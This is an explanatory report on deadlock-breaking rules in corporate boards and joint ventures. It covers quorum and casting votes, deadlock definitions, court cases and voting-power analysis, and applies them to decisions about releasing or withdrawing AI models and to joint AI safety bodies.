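# Deadlock-breaking provisions in corporate boards, joint ventures and AI safety bodies

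## How boards and joint ventures get stuck, and what happens when no rule covers it

A deadlock-breaking provision is a rule, agreed in advance, for what happens when people who must decide something together cannot agree. Lawyers write these rules into company charters, bylaws (a company's internal rulebook) and contracts between the owners of joint ventures. The rule may give one person an extra vote, send the question to an outsider, make one owner buy out the other, or dissolve the body. These provisions matter for artificial intelligence because a handful of directors at an AI developer may have to decide whether to release a powerful model to the public. They also matter for joint safety bodies, which are committees or boards through which several companies or states make decisions together about AI safety.

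A body is deadlocked when it must make a decision, has tried to, and cannot reach the vote its rules require. A board that splits evenly over next year's budget is probably deadlocked, but an even split over repainting the lobby is only a failed motion, because the board did not have to decide.

### How a board decides

Directors hold their power collectively, so one director among several, however senior, cannot act as the board. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, the *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, which contain the standard constitution for British private companies that do not write their own, give British directors the same responsibility.

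A board vote counts only if a minimum number of directors, called the quorum, is present. In Delaware, the quorum is a majority of all the seats on the board unless the company sets another figure, and the bylaws can lower it to as little as one third. The British default is two directors.

Most decisions then need a simple majority. Under Robert's Rules, the American manual of meeting procedure, that means more than half of the votes cast, so Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions* treat an abstention as having no effect. Delaware's default is more than half of the directors present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If five directors attend and two vote for a proposal, one votes against and two abstain, the proposal passes under Robert's Rules but fails under Delaware's default, which requires three votes in favor.

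Companies can change these defaults. A charter may require the approval of two thirds of the directors, or all of them, for certain decisions, and a Delaware charter may give some directors more votes than others. A decision that needs the consent of a named party, or more than a simple majority, is called a reserved matter. In a joint venture, reserved matters typically include changing the founding agreement, admitting a new owner and closing the business. They often also include the annual budget, which needs approval every year, even when the owners are on bad terms.

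### Joint ventures and equal ownership

A joint venture is a business that two or more independent parties own and govern. Each party keeps its own business, with its own interests, and sends people to the venture's board. Ankura, a consultancy that advises on such deals, reported in *Who's in Charge?* (2020) that 50:50 ownership was the most common structure among the 600 largest joint ventures formed since 1990. Chevron Phillips Chemical (2000) and the streaming service Hulu (2007) both began with equal ownership.

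The reasons for splitting a joint venture 50/50 are mostly practical. The partners put in about the same amount and neither will give up control, or the law requires a local partner to hold at least half. Sometimes neither partner wants the venture's finances consolidated into its own accounts.

When two owners have equal votes, neither can pass a decision alone. IFRS's *International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements*, an accounting standard, gives the example of two parties who each have 50% of the votes under a contract that requires 51%, so no decision passes without both. The owners also cannot break a tie on the board by voting as shareholders. The Delaware provision in FindLaw's *Quorum and required vote for stock corporations* requires a majority of the shares present on every matter except the election of directors, so two equal owners who disagree tie there as well.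 An election of directors also ties if each owner votes for its own candidates.

Equally owned joint ventures risk deadlock, but Ankura found that they last longer on average than other kinds. Partners may take more trouble to agree when they know that either can block the other. It may also be that partners who already trust each other tend to choose equal shares. Average lifespan alone can't show which explanation is right.

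Partners who chose a 50:50 split for accounting reasons might also fear that a deadlock clause would undo the benefit. Under the IFRS standard, a venture can still count as jointly controlled if it has a clause sending disputes to arbitration, even though the clause allows a decision that one owner opposed.

### Four situations that go by the same name

People use "deadlock" to mean a tied vote, a missing quorum, a veto, or a decision that nobody carries out. A rule written for one of these often doesn't resolve the others.

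The simplest kind of deadlock is a tied vote. In January 2022 the eight directors of Aerojet Rocketdyne, an American maker of rocket engines, disagreed over whom to nominate at the next election of directors. Four sided with the chief executive, Eileen Drake, and four with the executive chairman, Warren Lichtenstein. Drake's camp still approved a press release in the company's name that questioned Lichtenstein's motives, and it engaged the company's outside lawyers against the other four directors, paying a $250,000 retainer from company funds.

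The dispute reached Delaware's business court, where Will (2022), in *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc*, declared those acts unauthorised. With the board deadlocked, neither half had the better claim to the company's name or money, and running the company from day to day did not entitle the chief executive to act in the board's place. The decision fell to the shareholders, who elected Drake's candidates. Selinger, in *Aerojet Rocketdyne shareholders elect CEO slate to board*, reported that they took more than 75% of the votes cast, according to the Drake camp's own announcement. A venture with two equal owners has no outside shareholders who can break a deadlock this way.

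An odd number of directors makes ties less common but does not prevent them. *Tie Vote Fails*, guidance from the Association of Alaska School Boards, describes the ordinary case, in which one member of a five-person board abstains because of a conflict of interest and the others split two to two.

Aerojet's board also failed to reach a quorum, which was five of its eight directors. Three directors from Drake's camp called a special meeting on January 31, but Lichtenstein's four stayed away, so the meeting could not do business. Half of an even-numbered board can always block a meeting this way under a majority quorum, since half is never a majority. Lowering the quorum to a third, as Delaware permits, would defeat the boycott, but three of the eight directors could then hold a meeting, and two of those three could carry a vote.

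A board can lose its quorum without any disagreement among directors. Applied Energetics, a Delaware company, had three board seats but only one remaining director, who issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either, because one director out of three is not a quorum. Under the British standard articles, directors too few to form a quorum may still appoint more directors, or call a shareholders' meeting to do so.

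A chair's casting vote, an extra vote used to break a tie, is no help if the other side prevents a quorum by staying away. In a 1914 English case, a company had two directors and a quorum of two. The chairman had a casting vote, but the other director refused to attend meetings. The chairman met him off a train at Paddington station, proposed three new directors as they walked along the platform, and, when the other director objected, declared the motion carried on his casting vote. The High Court ruled that this was not a board meeting, and that when a board cannot function, the power to appoint directors passes to the shareholders.

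A veto can block a decision that has majority support, which can look like a tie from outside. In an example from the IFRS standard, party A has 50% of the votes, B has 30% and C has 20%, and a decision needs 75%. If A and C agree but B refuses, they lose with 70% of the votes. A can also block any decision but needs B to pass one, while C cannot block anything. A casting vote on the British model would not help A and C, because it applies only when the votes for and against are equal.

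A deadlock may not mean that anything has gone wrong. A party that bargained for a veto over the budget and then uses it is doing what the contract allows. Whoever drafts the rules has to decide which vetoes are final and which the other parties may eventually overcome.

In the last situation, the board reaches a decision but nobody can enforce it. Arm China is a joint venture that the British chip designer Arm set up in 2018, with 49% held by Arm and 51% by a consortium led by a Chinese investment fund. On June 4, 2020, its board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave. Pan, in *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues*, reported Arm's complaint that Wu had also refused to hand over the company chop, the seal that authenticates a Chinese company's documents. According to Caixin Global's *SoftBank's Arm Ltd. Says China CEO Fired for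 Serious Irregularities* (2020), Wu was still the registered legal representative, and with the seal he could block any change to the registration.

Yicai Global's *Board Decision to Replace CEO Is Illegal, Arm China Says* carried a statement in which Wu's side, writing in the venture's name, argued that the vote had no legal force because the board meeting had not been called according to the rules. The stand-off lasted nearly two years and, according to The Wire China, kept the venture from making major business changes. It ended in April 2022, when Arm (2022) announced that the board had voted unanimously for new leaders and that the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them as legal representative. Wu, who still held around 17% of the venture, continued his lawsuits.

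A tie-breaking rule would not have shortened this dispute, because there was no tie. The outcome depended on who had the seal and whose name was in the register. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably control of the passwords and servers that keep a model running. Staff matter too. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave over the board's dismissal of the chief executive.

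### What a tied vote leaves in place

Where no special provision applies, a tied motion fails because, as Cagle explains in *Tie Votes*, a motion needs a majority and half is not a majority. Under Robert's Rules, if a motion is ahead by one vote, a chair who has not yet voted can defeat it by voting no and creating a tie. In British companies that keep the standard articles, however, the chair has a casting vote to break ties, except on questions where a conflict of interest bars the chair from voting.

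The failure of a motion does not adopt its opposite. A member of a Tennessee school board wrote to Cagle about a search for a new superintendent. Three members wanted the search to finish between the end of April and the end of August 1996, and three wanted it to finish between September and the following March. If a motion for the later dates failed on a tie, the earlier dates would not win, because a motion for them would also fail 3–3. Cagle could recommend little beyond more discussion, consulting a lawyer and appointing an interim superintendent, and noted that the board might tie on that appointment too.

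When a motion fails, whatever was already the case continues. This default outcome depends on how things stood before the vote and on how the motion was worded. For example, an AI developer might have four directors, two of whom believe that a certain model is too dangerous for public use and two of whom believe that it is safe enough. Nobody has a casting vote, and nobody changes their mind.

| Before the vote | Motion | After a 2–2 vote |
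|---|---|---|
| The model is unreleased, and only the board can release it | Release the model | It stays unreleased |
| The public is already using the model | Withdraw the model | It stays in use |
| The model is unreleased, and managers can release it without asking the board | Stop the release | Managers can go ahead |

A tied vote defeats the motion, so the two cautious directors get their way when the motion is to release a model, and the other two get theirs when the motion is to withdraw one already in use. The same four people, with the same opinions about the same model, can therefore tie the day before a release and the day after it, with opposite effects. The side that the default favours also has little reason to compromise, since it wins if nobody changes their vote.

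Managers may be able to release the model even when the board is split. Boards leave a great deal to managers, and *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* let directors delegate any of their powers on whatever terms they think fit. If the directors have given managers the power to release models, a split board cannot take it back, because that needs a majority. In the Aerojet case, Will found that a chief executive's ordinary authority did not cover a press release and a lawsuit against half the board. But those were extraordinary acts, and a company that releases a new model every few months could argue that a release is routine. It would be better to put in writing, before the vote, whether managers can release models without board approval.

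### Four families of remedy

A casting vote gives one person, usually the chair, a second vote when the numbers are equal. Escalation sends the decision to an outsider, such as an arbitrator or an industry expert. *Slow Dancing in a Burning Room*, a note on 50/50 partnerships by the law firm AGG, mentions partners who left their ties to a college professor, and others who relied on a coin flip or a paintball battle. Under a buy-sell clause, one owner buys the other's share and can then decide alone. Dissolution ends the company and distributes what it holds, and a court may order it if the owners have agreed on no way to break the deadlock.

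## Defining the deadlock: subjects, deadlines and the rule that holds meanwhile

None of these remedies can start until somebody shows that a deadlock exists, so the contract has to define "deadlock". The owners of EOS, an American lip balm company, did not define it. Jonathan Teller controlled about 85% of the holding company and Sanjiv Mehra about 15%, but they ran it as equals on a two-person board that could act only if both agreed. Their agreement required the board to dissolve the company if a vote ended in deadlock.

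In September 2019 Teller wanted to oust Mehra but lacked the 90% of ownership votes needed to remove him from the board, so he set out to create a deadlock. He called a board meeting at a day's notice without giving its purpose, and brought a script from his lawyers and dissolution papers he had already signed. He proposed removing Mehra from the management of a subsidiary. Mehra refused to vote and proposed removing Teller instead. Teller declared a deadlock and dissolved the company, which gave him voting control of the subsidiary.

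In *Mehra v. Teller* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the dissolution, though the judge described the clause as "a trapdoor with a hair trigger". The contract did not define "deadlock", so the judge used a definition from earlier cases, under which a board is deadlocked when it fails to reach the required vote and the disagreement is genuine. Teller had contrived the meeting, but the two men really did disagree about who should run the company. The court rejected the argument from Mehra's side that the word "deadlock" implies some effort to settle the matter first, so a drafter who wants the parties to make that effort has to require it in the contract.

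### Which decisions count

Most clauses start from the reserved matters. *Navigating a shareholders agreement* (2019), by the law firm HFW, treats any failure to agree on one as a deadlock, whether or not the owners hold equal shares. That is probably too broad, since the parties may want some vetoes to be final. A useful test for each matter is whether they could accept having no decision on it. The clause can omit acquisitions, because a venture can carry on without one, but it should cover the appointment of a chief executive, because a venture cannot go long without one.

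Some contracts define deadlock by a general test of harm. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Deadlock Event Clause in Contracts*, a collection of real contract wording, treats a failed resolution as a deadlock only if the failure has a "material adverse effect". This excludes trivial disputes, but the parties can then argue about whether the harm is material, and so whether they are deadlocked.

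A list is easier to apply but is never complete. Ankura found that 61% of the agreements it reviewed had no rule for unlisted decisions. It suggests adding one sentence that leaves the day-to-day ones to the venture's managers.

### Failed votes, abstentions and absences

At EOS, a single vote was enough to establish a deadlock. The Law Insider clause requires a resolution to fail at two successive shareholder meetings within three months. Ghanem, Obeid and Ata (2025), in *Joint Ventures 2025*, describe a Kuwaiti venture that sent a dispute to a neutral director only after it had lasted beyond three scheduled board meetings. On a board that meets quarterly, the third meeting comes six months after the first. A clause that counts meetings should also set the time between them and let either side call the next one.

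Abstentions need their own rule. The sample agreement in Scherer's *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements* (2018) counts a shareholder's abstention as a vote against. The Delaware judge treated Mehra's refusal to vote the same way, because the board needed both votes. In some Indian agreements, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, an abstention counts only when it happens at two or three consecutive meetings. This lets a director who wants another week to read the figures abstain once without triggering the procedure.

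Careless wording in a deadlock definition does the most damage when a party is absent. A contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Deadlock Clause in Contracts* refers to successive board meetings "at which a quorum is present". With such wording, a party can stop meetings from counting towards a deadlock by staying away. The definition for Mexico in *Joint Ventures 2025* (Kaye Trueba, Sánchez and Santillán, 2025) avoids this by including a board's repeated failure to reach a quorum.

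### Who declares it, and how long each stage lasts

Someone then has to trigger the deadlines. One contract in Law Insider's *JV Deadlock Sample Clauses* lets any two directors appointed by the same owner declare a deadlock in writing. The contract that counts only meetings with a quorum lets either owner send the other's chief executive a written notice describing the issue in reasonable detail. The two chief executives must then meet within 25 business days.

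The written description matters because people misstate things in angry meetings. Teller's spoken motion would have removed Mehra as a "member" of the subsidiary, when he meant "manager". The judge excused the mistake because the written resolution was correct. A notice also sets the date from which every later deadline runs.

In *Joint Ventures*, the British law firm Foot Anstey advises setting the length of each stage by weighing the time people need to settle against the harm that delay does to the business. The next stage should begin automatically when time runs out, because if both sides have to agree to move on, the side that prefers the status quo can refuse.

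### What applies in the meantime

An interim rule governs the business while the parties resolve the deadlock. The usual rule is that last year's budget continues if the board can't agree on a new one. *Joint Ventures 2025* (Bakar, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the common American provisions under the heading "Status Quo Prevails". Ankura adds that some agreements raise the old budget by a set percentage, often tied to inflation.

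Carrying over the budget keeps wages and suppliers paid, but it favors a partner who wants spending to stay about the same. Suppose last year's budget was $10 million, one partner wants $14 million this year, and the other wants no increase. If the carried-over budget rises by 3%, the venture spends $10.3 million, and the cautious partner gets nearly everything it asked for without conceding anything. A time limit on the carry-over, say one year, would give that partner a reason to negotiate. A new venture has no old budget to carry over, so Ankura suggests that the partners agree on a business plan for the first two to five years before they sign.

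The interim rule should also cover who acts for the company. In 2010, directors nominated by one owner of PPL Shipyard, a Singapore company, stayed away from board meetings just as the company became involved in a lawsuit between its owners. The other directors appointed lawyers for the company without a quorum. In *Tang Kin Fei and others v Chang Benety and others* (2010), the Singapore High Court had to decide which of those appointments were valid, and its decision was appealed. A sentence naming the person who instructs the company's lawyers during a deadlock would have left much less to dispute.

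### What 30 real agreements contained

Few contracts contain all of this. Ankura reviewed 30 agreements for 50:50 joint ventures, looking at 38 kinds of decision and at what happened when the owners disagreed. The study first appeared as *Decision Making in 50:50 Joint Ventures* (2020) on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, under the name of another consultancy, Water Street Partners.

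| Provision | Share of the 30 agreements |
|---|---|
| Escalation to senior people inside the owner companies | 80% |
| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| Outcomes tailored to particular deadlocks | 43% |
| Old budget carries over (one kind of tailored outcome) | 30% |
| Exit, by buyout or by ending the venture | 27% |
| Non-binding mediation | 17% |

The shares overlap because one agreement can contain several provisions. Tailored outcomes also include "sole risk" terms, which let one partner make an investment alone and bear its costs. Ankura concluded that most of the agreements had only boilerplate, the standard wording lawyers reuse across contracts. It considered this wording too cumbersome for routine business disputes, such as those over budgets and senior appointments.

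Ankura does not say how it chose the 30 agreements. Even if they were a random sample, the true share with an exit provision could be anywhere between about 14% and 44%. The firm also sells help drafting these clauses, so it has an interest in finding them inadequate.

The bigger limitation is that Ankura counted clauses but did not track what happened to the ventures, so its figures don't show that ventures with boilerplate deadlocked more often. The study does show that companies sign equal partnerships without a plan for a budget deadlock. A drafter shouldn't assume that the standard form contains one.

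### Triggers that fire too easily or never

The EOS clause was too easy to trigger. Teller needed only one vote on a motion he knew Mehra would oppose, and the consequence was dissolution. The requirement that a deadlock be genuine gave Mehra some protection, but only in court, where the case took a three-day trial and was decided 16 months after the meeting.

Requiring a second vote makes an ambush harder. So does a cooling-off period, during which nobody may use the drastic remedies for a set time after the declaration. Mehra testified that he might have agreed to step down if given a choice and some time to think. But a party determined to leave can wait out any cooling-off period, so the final remedy should be one that both sides could accept.

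The opposite mistake is to set too many conditions. A clause might require two failed votes, a quorum at both meetings, proof of serious harm and a notice signed by both owners. Each condition sounds sensible, but it also gives a party that prefers the status quo a way to stop the process. The joint signature is the worst, because owners who are already in dispute must agree that they are deadlocked. It is safer to let either side give notice alone.

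### When one side stays away

Refusing to attend is a common tactic in joint venture disputes, according to the law firm Ashurst's *When no one shows up*. The usual countermeasure is to adjourn the meeting and lower the quorum for the next attempt. India's Companies Act does this for shareholder meetings. Under *Section 103. Quorum for meetings* (2013), if too few people have arrived after half an hour, the meeting moves to the following week, the company gives at least three days' notice, and whoever then attends is the quorum. For board meetings, Indian Kanoon's *Section 174(4) in The Companies Act, 2013* (2013) postpones the meeting for a week without lowering the quorum.

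An adjournment clause may not stop directors from blocking meetings by boycotting them. Pirate Studios, a Singapore company, had eight directors: four appointed by a lender, two by the founders and two by other shareholders. A quorum was a majority of the board, including at least one founders' director and one lender's director. If a meeting lacked a quorum, it could be adjourned for seven days and then for seven more. At the third attempt, a majority was no longer required, but at least one founders' director and one lender's director still had to attend. The founders' directors could therefore block every meeting by staying away.

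On November 24, 2025, only the lender's four directors attended the board meeting. They went ahead at the first attempt and passed resolutions, one of which would have made the lender the majority shareholder. The Singapore High Court declared the resolutions invalid in *Create the Future LP v Pirate Studios Pte Ltd* (2026). The judge reasoned that a quorum rule of this kind exists to stop one camp from outvoting the other. The company's constitution offered other routes, including escalation to senior people and written resolutions signed by a majority of directors. The lender's four directors were half the board, so they could not have passed a written resolution alone.

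In the shipyard case, the Singapore High Court quoted an earlier Singapore judge who saw nothing wrong with staying away from meetings under an agreed quorum rule, even if the company ended up being wound up. But staying away blocks everything on the agenda, including matters that a simple majority could otherwise decide. New York Business Divorce (2018), a law blog, doubts that a 100% quorum with no provision for a no-show makes sense in most companies.

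A better design puts the veto in the voting rule. The founders, for example, could still veto a list of reserved matters, but their absence from an adjourned meeting would not stop the board from dealing with anything else. If they stay away twice when a reserved matter is on the agenda, the clause can treat that as two failed votes and start the deadlock procedure.

Courts can sometimes order a shareholders' meeting. In *Schofield v Jones*, a director applied to the High Court of England and Wales for a meeting at which one member would be a quorum. But a court application is a poor substitute for a deadlock clause when the decision cannot wait.

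### Adding up the days

A clause might require two failed votes a week apart, then allow ten days for senior executives to negotiate and twenty for mediation. In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties settle but cannot impose a decision.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days since first vote |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The first vote fails | 0 |
| Monday, March 8 | The second vote fails, and one side gives notice | 7 |
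| Thursday, March 18 | The executives run out of time | 17 |
| Wednesday, April 7 | Mediation ends | 37 |

If the contract's deadlines for the executives and the mediation are in business days, the last date moves to April 19, or 49 days, and public holidays could push it later. Even then, the parties may have no decision, because mediation is not binding.

Suppose two AI developers offer a model through a joint venture. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, they learn that outside researchers will publish a way around the model's safeguards in 72 hours. The board has to decide by 9 a.m. on Thursday whether to take the model offline. The week between the two votes is by itself more than twice as long as the board has.

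Mediation has to go, since it could use up the whole period without producing an answer. So does any cooling-off period. The rest has to run in hours:

- **Monday, 9 a.m.:** notice goes to every director, with the motion in writing.
- **Monday, 9 p.m.:** the board votes by video call, and an absent director counts as a vote against.
- **Tuesday, 9 a.m.:** the board votes again. If the motion fails, the deadlock begins without further notice.
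- **Wednesday, 9 a.m.:** the two owners' chief executives run out of time, and the question goes to an outsider whom the owners chose when they signed the contract.
- **Thursday, 9 a.m.:** the outsider's answer is due.

This schedule gives up most of the protection against a manufactured deadlock, because that protection consisted largely of time. The fast procedure should therefore apply only to a short list of urgent decisions, and it should never end in a buyout or dissolution. The interim rule also needs separate thought, because a clause that preserves the status quo would keep the model online for the full 72 hours, and longer if the outsider is late. When a decision is this urgent, the interim rule may determine the outcome before anyone has made the decision.

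## Giving one person the last word: board size, casting votes and divided authority

The quickest remedies need no extra stage because someone in the meeting already holds the deciding vote. In the 72-hour timetable for the jointly offered model, the two chief executives and the outsider take two of the three days. A chair with a casting vote could have settled the question at the first vote on Monday evening. The drawback is that one side must accept, perhaps years in advance, that it will lose some arguments.

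The mildest way to give one person the last word is to have an odd number of board seats. AGG suggests a three-person board for 50:50 owners. If each owner appoints the same number of directors, the odd seat has to go to somebody else, usually an independent director whom both accept. This makes the independent very powerful. If each owner appoints four directors who always vote together, any two of the three camps make a majority, so the independent's single vote carries as much weight as either owner's four.

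If the independent director resigns, the board has an even number of directors again, and the owners must agree on a successor, possibly during the dispute that the successor will decide. AGG's sample clause for an outside tie-breaker has the same weakness, because the owners must agree on a replacement if the named person will not serve. Agreeing on a list of reserves at signing would fix this.

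A casting vote lets the owners break a deadlock without having to find someone else to decide. The chair usually holds it, although at Anthropic the chief executive holds a tie-break. On the International Space Station, the chair can decide when the partners fail to agree. In a joint venture, the chair's casting vote favours whichever owner appoints the chair, so the owners may rotate the chair every year.

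Rotating the casting vote suits decisions that recur, such as budgets. It works poorly for decisions that nobody can undo, because the owner with the vote this year has a reason to rush them through before the year ends, and the other owner has a reason to stall until the next one begins. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is one such decision, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

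The owners can also divide the last word by subject, with one deciding disputes about manufacturing, for example, and the other disputes about sales.

### Where to write it down

Article 13 of the British standard articles gives a casting vote to whoever chairs the meeting, including a stand-in when the usual chair is away. In a 50:50 venture with one director from each owner, this default lets the chair use a second vote to pass a proposal that the other director opposes. Owners who want equal control have to remove article 13.

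Delaware has no such default. Section 141(d) of its General Corporation Law lets a company's charter, but not its bylaws, give some directors more votes than others. That distinction caused trouble for Sempermed USA, a joint venture formed in 1998 to make surgical gloves and sell them in the United States.

Semperit, an Austrian rubber company, and Sri Trang, a Thai one, each appointed four of the eight directors of their joint venture, Sempermed. The joint venture agreement gave a casting vote to a chair chosen from Semperit's four, except on three matters: large new investments or the closure of a line of business, large disposals of assets, and changes to the management rules. Sempermed's bylaws included the casting vote, but its charter did not.

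In January 2015 the board voted on how much the venture should pay Semperit for the use of its trademark. The royalty had started at $10 a year. Semperit's directors proposed 1.75% of net sales, or about $2.6 million based on 2013 sales. A valuation firm had put the fair rate at 2%. The board split four to four, the chair carried the motion with his casting vote, and a Sri Trang director sued the next day.

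In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, Laster (2015) wrote that the casting-vote bylaw conflicted with the statute. At that early stage, however, he found only that the claim was "colorable", meaning not frivolous, and ordered a two-day trial. Semperit's directors proposed moving the casting vote into the charter, but that needed the shareholders' approval, and if Sri Trang refused, Semperit would have to take the matter to arbitration in Zurich. Putting the same provision in the charter in 1998 would have avoided the argument over the bylaw.

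The chair had also used his casting vote to approve a payment to the company that nominated him. A joint venture could withhold the casting vote on any of its contracts with the owner that appointed the chair, which would go further than the British exception for conflicts of interest.

A Delaware charter can instead give the chair two votes on everything. When all four members of a four-person board attend, this produces the same results as a casting vote, but in other settings it does not. Under section 141(d), the chair also has the extra vote on committees they sit on, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. This makes ties possible on a three-person committee, because the other two members together have as many votes as the chair.

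It also seems to change the quorum, because a majority of directors under the section then means a majority of their votes. On a four-person board where the chair has two of the five votes, the chair and one other director would make a quorum, and the chair could outvote that director two to one. A clause that gives the chair a second vote only when there is a tie is safer.

The law firm Mintz warns that venture investors usually think of section 141(d) only as a rule about how many votes each director has. A veto held by one named director is arguably also a greater voting power, so it would be prudent to put the veto in the charter too.

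### How much power a casting vote carries

The Banzhaf measure of voting power, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, counts the ways the other directors could vote that would let one director's vote change the result. It treats every pattern of votes as equally likely.

Suppose a board has four directors and needs three votes to pass a motion. Each director faces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of votes from the other three.

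| Yes votes among the other three | Number of patterns | Director without a casting vote | Chair with a casting vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Motion fails either way | Motion fails either way |
| 1 | 3 | Motion fails either way | Decisive |
| 2 | 3 | Decisive | Decisive |
| 3 | 1 | Motion passes either way | Motion passes either way |
| **Decisive in** | **8** | **3** | **6** |

On a four-person board, a casting vote doubles the chair's power and reduces that of each other director. When the chair votes yes, the motion needs only one more vote, so another director is decisive only if both remaining colleagues vote no. When the chair votes no, the motion needs all three other votes, so that director is decisive only if both colleagues vote yes. Each director other than the chair is therefore decisive in 2 of the 8 ways the rest of the board can vote, down from 3 without the casting vote.

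If the company adds a fifth director and nobody has a casting vote, each director is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote.

| Board | Chair decisive | Each other director decisive | Voting patterns in which the motion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directors | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 16 |
| Four directors, chair has a casting vote | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
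| Five directors | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 16 of 32 |

Six out of 16 equals three out of eight, so by this measure the original four directors lose nothing when a fifth joins. Both remedies also raise the share of voting patterns in which a motion passes from 31% to 50%. If the motion is to release an AI model, the cautious directors lose some of the protection that a tie gave them.

Directors don't vote at random, and assuming that they do can be badly wrong in a joint venture. Counting each director separately makes the chair of an eight-person board with a casting vote decisive in 70 of 128 cases and each other director in 30, which suggests that Sri Trang's four directors still had some influence. But if each owner's directors vote together, there are only two voters, and each can block the other unless one has a casting vote. Semperit's casting vote then wins it every dispute outside the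 three excepted matters, and Sri Trang's votes never change the result of those disputes.

### When the power to break ties backfires

The person with the casting vote would sometimes do better without it. Brams, Felsenthal and Maoz trace this finding, the chair's paradox, to Robin Farquharson's 1969 work on strategic voting. In an example, a committee of three, chaired by member A, chooses among three options in a single ballot, and the option with the most votes wins.

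| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chair) | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary* points out that with three voters, a tie happens only if each option gets one vote. The option that A voted for then wins. If all three vote for their favourites, there is a tie and A gets x.

But suppose they all know one another's preferences and vote strategically. Teaching slides from Florida State University begin with the chair, A. If B and C vote for the same option, A's vote makes no difference. If they split, A can make x win by voting for it. A therefore votes for x.

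B and C know that x will win unless they both vote for the same alternative. C likes y least, so C votes for z. If B then votes for y, the result is a three-way tie and x, B's last choice, wins. B therefore votes for z, which is A's last choice but wins by two votes to one.

B and C vote together because they know that splitting their votes would let A decide. If A gave the tie-break to B, x would win for the same reason. B would vote for y, and A and C, who both prefer x to y, would vote for x.

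This result depends on there being at least three options. With only two, each member can vote for the one they prefer, and the others have no compromise to unite behind. Most board votes have only two options, because directors vote yes or no on a motion. Niemi, Bjurulf and Blewis (1983) studied procedures that break a larger choice into a series of two-way votes. They found that a chair with both an ordinary vote and a tie-breaking vote was more likely to get their first choice than a member with only an ordinary vote. A chair who could only break ties did worse than an ordinary member.

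Even with three options, the bad result is not certain. Alós-Ferrer (2022), in *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, objects that the classic argument relies on a disputed way of ruling out strategies. Under a more widely accepted test, whether a voting pattern survives small mistakes, two patterns remain. One is the paradox, and in the other B votes for y, C settles for x, and A wins.

The preferences also have to run in a circle, which is unlikely when the options lie on a scale. For example, a director who most wants to withhold a model will probably rank a limited release above a full one. Preferences among three rival candidates for chief executive could more easily form a circle. A board with a casting vote should therefore vote on three candidates in pairs rather than in a single ballot.

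### Boards that reject what every director prefers

A casting vote or an odd number of seats helps only when the votes would otherwise tie. In *Deadlock on the Board*, Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) describe how a board can deadlock without a tie. In their mathematical model, a board can vote down a proposal that every director thinks is better than the status quo.

Suppose a company has a weak chief executive and a better candidate is available. One director represents an investor who wants the company to sell off divisions, and another is an executive who wants an insider in charge. Both think the candidate would be an improvement. But each may prefer to keep the weak chief executive for now, because a good one will be hard to replace later, when a divestment specialist or a promising insider comes along.

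In the model, a board votes twice, by simple majority. Each time it has an incumbent, who could be a chief executive or a policy, and one alternative. All directors value quality, and each also gets a private benefit if the winner is of the type that director favours. The benefit may be personal gain, or the director may sincerely believe that this type is better for the company. No majority favours the same type. The board keeps a worse incumbent at the first vote when

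*p* × *b* ≥ 1/*δ* + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2

Here *v*₀ is the incumbent's quality and *v*₁ the candidate's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The private benefit is *b*, *p* is the chance that a given director's favoured type appears at the second vote, and *δ* is how much directors care about the second period relative to the first.

Suppose there are three directors, the incumbent scores 0.2, the candidate scores 0.6, and each director has a one-in-four chance of seeing their favoured type next time. If the two periods matter equally, *δ* is 1 and the right-hand side is 1.4, so the private benefit must be at least 5.6, more than five times the gap between the worst possible chief executive and the best. If the second period matters ten times as much as the first, the right-hand side falls to 0.5 and a benefit of 2 is enough. In the model, this kind of deadlock requires strong private preferences, a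 long horizon, or both.

The same calculation can lead directors to replace a good chief executive with a worse one who will be easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues call this "anti-deadlock" and suggest that rules that slow change can protect against it.

In this model, "diversity" means only that directors have different preferences about the company's decisions. Shareholders do better with a diverse board if directors' private preferences are weak, because no group can impose its favourites. A board with a like-minded majority can be better when those preferences are strong. The majority will favour its own type of candidate, but it has no reason to block good candidates of other types, since it knows it will also win the next vote.

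ECGI's policy summary *Deadlock on the Board* also recommends shorter terms for directors and advises against giving shareholders full control over elections. Directors who have some say over future appointments can expect to be in the majority later, so they have less reason to obstruct now. But they should not have complete control over appointments, because their own preferences would then dominate the board.

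Shorter terms would probably do less to prevent deadlock in a joint venture than on a corporate board. A director may leave after two years, but the owner who chose that director will also choose the next one, and the owner plans for the life of the venture. The same applies to a joint safety body whose members represent AI developers. A company might reject a sound testing standard because it hopes its own will be adopted later.

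The evidence for the model is thin. Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* gives the example of Uber, which went months without a chief executive in the summer of 2017, although any of the candidates seemed better than none. Donaldson and colleagues cite press reports in which some people said that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, wanted a weak successor so that he could return. That motive would fit the model, but the eight directors also disagreed about the candidates, and ordinary disagreement could have caused the same delay.

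### Dividing the last word by subject

When two drug companies develop a medicine together, they often run the project through a joint steering committee with members from both. These committees work by consensus, but some contracts let one partner decide if the committee can't agree. *Hybrid administrative interfaces* (Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues, 2024) examined biopharmaceutical alliances and found support for the idea that contracts provide for this when a stalemate would be costly.

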